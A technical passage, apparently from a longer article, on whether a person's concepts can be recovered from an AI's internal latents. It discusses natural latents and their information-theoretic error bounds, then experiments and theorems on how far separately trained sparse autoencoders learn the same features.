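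The same is true whenever both models are invertible. Each of the person's concepts is then a function of some or all of the AI's latents, and somebody has to learn that function from examples. The AI's sparse structure makes this easier only if the concept depends on few latents. A weaker match may also be possible, since *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng et al.) shows that groups of latents can correspond between two models even where single latents do not.

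### Natural latents

A person may describe a gas by its temperature, while a much finer model tracks its molecules. Reordering or rescaling can't turn one number into billions, but the finer model still contains the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a latent carries over to another model, however fine that model is. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions.

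In their setup, the observations divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of the gas. Call the person's latent A and the AI's latent B. Either may be a single number or a long list. The theory uses two conditions:

- A latent mediates between the parts if they are independent once somebody knows its value: P(x₁, x₂ | A) = P(x₁ | A) · P(x₂ | A).
- A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

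A natural latent satisfies both. Temperature nearly does, because either region of the gas gives a precise estimate of it and, given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that the person's and the AI's models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that A and B each mediate between X₁ and X₂. A is then guaranteed to be a function of whatever B the AI uses if and only if A is natural.

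The "if" half has a short proof. Given B, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But redundancy makes them equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. A is therefore constant given B, so B determines A. For the "only if" half, X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known. The same reasoning applies to X₂, so the AI might use either one as its latent B. If A is a function of B in both cases, each part determines A, which is what redundancy means.

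The theorem has to assume that A mediates. Without this assumption, a constant would qualify as a translatable concept because it is a function of every latent, as a comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. If only the AI's latent is natural, but the person's mediates, then the AI's latent is a function of the person's. The person then has the information needed to work out the AI's concept, but the AI's latent may lack some of the information in the person's.

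Exact natural latents are rare, because they require two parts of the world to agree perfectly on some quantity. The approximate version measures the failures in bits. Let ε_med be the dependence that remains between the parts once somebody knows B, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about A that remains after seeing one part. Then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A for someone who knows B. Small violations therefore do only limited damage, a property that many identifiability theorems lack. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a more compact, algebraic proof of the underlying theorem. An earlier post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, makes a similar argument when one latent is a function of the other plus independent noise.

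### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes nothing about the mixing function. It can be noisy, non-smooth or impossible to invert, and every latent can affect every observation in any direction. The two models can also have different numbers of latents. Both conditions stay the same if each part is recorded differently, for example by changing the units within X₁ or replacing its pixels with frequencies.

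The division into parts does matter, however. Suppose two cameras film the two balls, and each camera's pictures form one part. Each camera shows both positions, and if the cameras' noise is independent, the positions explain everything the pictures have in common. The pair of positions is then a natural latent, but so is any invertible function of the pair, such as the average and gap together. To single out the red ball, a modeller has to choose parts that share only its position, such as the pixels along the red track in each camera's picture.

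The guarantee also covers only what information the AI's latent contains, not where that information is. In the proof, the AI's latent could be the raw data X₁. The person's concept would then be a function of the AI's latent, but calculating it would mean starting from the data again. A match up to order and scale would be much more useful, because it would point to one variable inside the AI. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest one that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

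An AI that predicts the shared observations better than the person does violates the assumption of equal predictions. The theorem allows the two to disagree about other observations, so the person can look for parts of the world on which they agree.

### A coin and two sensors

A hidden variable can be approximately redundant without having a sparse influence. One example is the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of heads, when all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any flips. After 1,000 flips, either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02 (one standard error, for a nearly fair coin), so the bias is approximately redundant. It also mediates, because the flips are independent given the bias. But its influence is as dense as possible, because it affects every flip.

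Now suppose a magnet of unknown strength affects the last 100 flips. Every flip that responds to the magnet also responds to the bias, so structural sparsity fails. (The theorems about Jacobians don't cover heads and tails anyway, but they wouldn't apply to continuous measurements with this pattern either.) The bias is still an approximate natural latent between the two halves. The second half has 400 flips that the magnet doesn't affect, which are enough to estimate the bias to within 0.025.

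No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so one has to round it before measuring the uncertainty in bits. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, the bias has about 3.4 bits of uncertainty before any flips and about 0.5 bits after 500. Under the bound, any mediating latent then determines the rounded bias to within about 1 bit, which is fairly loose. With 50,000 flips, the bound would tighten to about 0.1 bits.

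The flips have to be grouped here because a part made of a single flip would reveal little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a die, for which their error bound is much better when the rolls are split into two halves than when each roll is a separate part.

They also work out an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Let A record whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about A, since the majority is hard to predict only if the coin is nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about A. But A is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will both almost certainly give a majority of heads, so even when A is known, the number of heads in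 one batch helps predict the number in the other.

A thermometer and a humidity sensor can illustrate the opposite case. If temperature affects only the thermometer and humidity affects only the humidity sensor, the map is perfectly sparse. If temperature and humidity also vary independently, the humidity reading carries no information about temperature. Temperature is therefore not redundant, and an AI could predict both readings equally well without a latent for it, by treating the thermometer's variation as noise. A second thermometer would make temperature redundant.

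Structural sparsity therefore suits causes with their own local effects, while naturalness suits causes that have the same effect in many places. Naturalness suits the legal status of money, for example, because it can be inferred from the behavior of almost any large group of shops.

### Do two sparse autoencoders agree?

Researchers can test directly whether two modellers agree by training the same method twice. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Two sparse autoencoders with the same observations, objective and dictionary size, differing only in their random starting values, are more alike than a person and an AI are.

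Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can still learn many different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two runs one to one. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Runs with about 33,000 features, trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Runs with 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

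Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so each run misses some features that a person would recognize. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to an objective with many local optima, where training can get stuck. This differs from a tie between equally good models, because two runs can stop at different suboptimal solutions even if a theorem proves that the best solution is unique.

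In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones. As the training text increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

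The unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that the runs often recovered the same region but with different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen by simulating 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost perfectly in every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In the earlier sections' terms, the learners recovered the plane as a block but not the coordinates within it. They note that the simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network has the same cause.

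In their comparison with an untrained GPT-2, almost no features were stable, yet automatic tests could still rate the features as interpretable. Interpretability is therefore poor evidence that another modeller would find the same feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cautions that sparse autoencoders can perform alike without having the same features.

### Larger dictionaries are not just finer ones

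If an AI's model were simply finer than a person's, each of the person's concepts might split neatly into several of the AI's. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes. Adding some of a larger dictionary's features to a smaller dictionary improved it, so the smaller one had missed something. For example, a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and a 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. Other features of the larger dictionary combined several features of the smaller one.

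Sparsity itself favors features that combine concepts. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colors. A dictionary of six features, one for each shape and one for each color, reconstructs each input with two active features. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per input, but recovering the concept "blue" from it requires adding up three features.

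To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The second autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into directions for science, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E, among others. These combinations captured only 55% of the variation among the directions, but many features clearly were not basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose.

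### When must the dictionaries match?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem in the form that the translation argument needs. It compares two trained sparse autoencoders directly, without mentioning true features. Their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign, under these conditions:

- Both reconstruct the data with little error.
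- Features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. More precisely, take all the features active in either of two inputs. For any code z that uses only these features, the squared length of the reconstruction Dz must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z, where D is the dictionary. Two features at an angle of 60 degrees, for example, give δ = 0.5.
- The combinations are varied. For any feature, two random inputs must sometimes share that feature and no other, and for any two features, one must sometimes be active in the first input and the other in the second, with no overlap.
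- The strengths of the features active together vary enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are active features.

The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem does not apply to dictionaries of different sizes, but the last condition helps explain the blue square example. If "blue" and "square" vary in strength independently, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce every mixture of them. The single direction can replace the two only if their strengths always keep the same ratio.

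Nelson and colleagues also prove that, with some shared dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features for the same inputs. They therefore compared which features were active in separate runs. The table shows the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Sparse autoencoder | Simulated data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
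|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Features can have negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Penalty on similar directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| More powerful encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On the simulated data, which came from a sparse dictionary, different runs of the full method agreed almost perfectly. On the two real networks, the method had the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement between runs. A score of 0.375 means that two runs with 40 active features each typically had about 22 in common. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that the activity of real networks doesn't come from a sparse dictionary of this size, in which case low error would not identify a single solution.

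Other theorems require stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery when the true features are so rare that almost no input has two at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) doesn't require the number of features to be known in advance, but it does require few features per input and nearly orthogonal directions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that sparse autoencoders can identify features under similar assumptions, and that codes with at most K active features are unique if the absolute value of the cosine between every pair of directions is below 1/(2K − 1).

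With 40 active features, that limit is 0.013. Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and any dictionary of that size must contain two directions with a cosine of at least 0.033. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover sparse autoencoders of that size, though their codes could still be unique because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Known concepts and sparse computation

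Even features that reappear in every run may not be the ones a person has in mind. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. Most features of the sparse autoencoders tracked only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. A simple classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. Classifiers trained on labeled examples usually found the concepts better than any sparse autoencoder did.

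Mueller and colleagues then increased the feature that best matched each concept and measured how the network's later activity changed. They scored selectivity by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the combined effect on the others. The average score was below 1 for every type of sparse autoencoder reported, and as low as 0.25, so the unintended effects were larger in total. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features can't explain the unintended effects. Even a feature that matches a person's concept well can therefore be a poor way to change that concept alone.

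One response is to require sparsity in how the network computes with its features, as well as in which features are active. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input of a network layer and one on its output. They penalize the absolute values of the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features, so that each output feature depends on few input features. This is closer to mechanism sparsity than to structural sparsity, because the derivatives relate earlier latents to later ones rather than latents to observations.

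The penalty removed most of the large derivatives with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality, and automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same. Training took about twice as long as training a single ordinary sparse autoencoder. A derivative describes only small changes, but here it also predicted larger ones well. For 97.7% of the feature pairs tested, it almost exactly predicted the effect of lowering an input feature by 1, when a typical value was 2.5.

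The derivatives were much sparser in trained networks than in networks with random weights, and the penalty helped more in the trained ones, so part of the sparsity comes from what the network has learned and not from the method alone. Such a penalty could in principle choose between dictionaries that describe the activity equally well but differ in how sparse they make the computation. But Farnik and colleagues measured sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability, so their results don't show whether two separate runs would find the same features.
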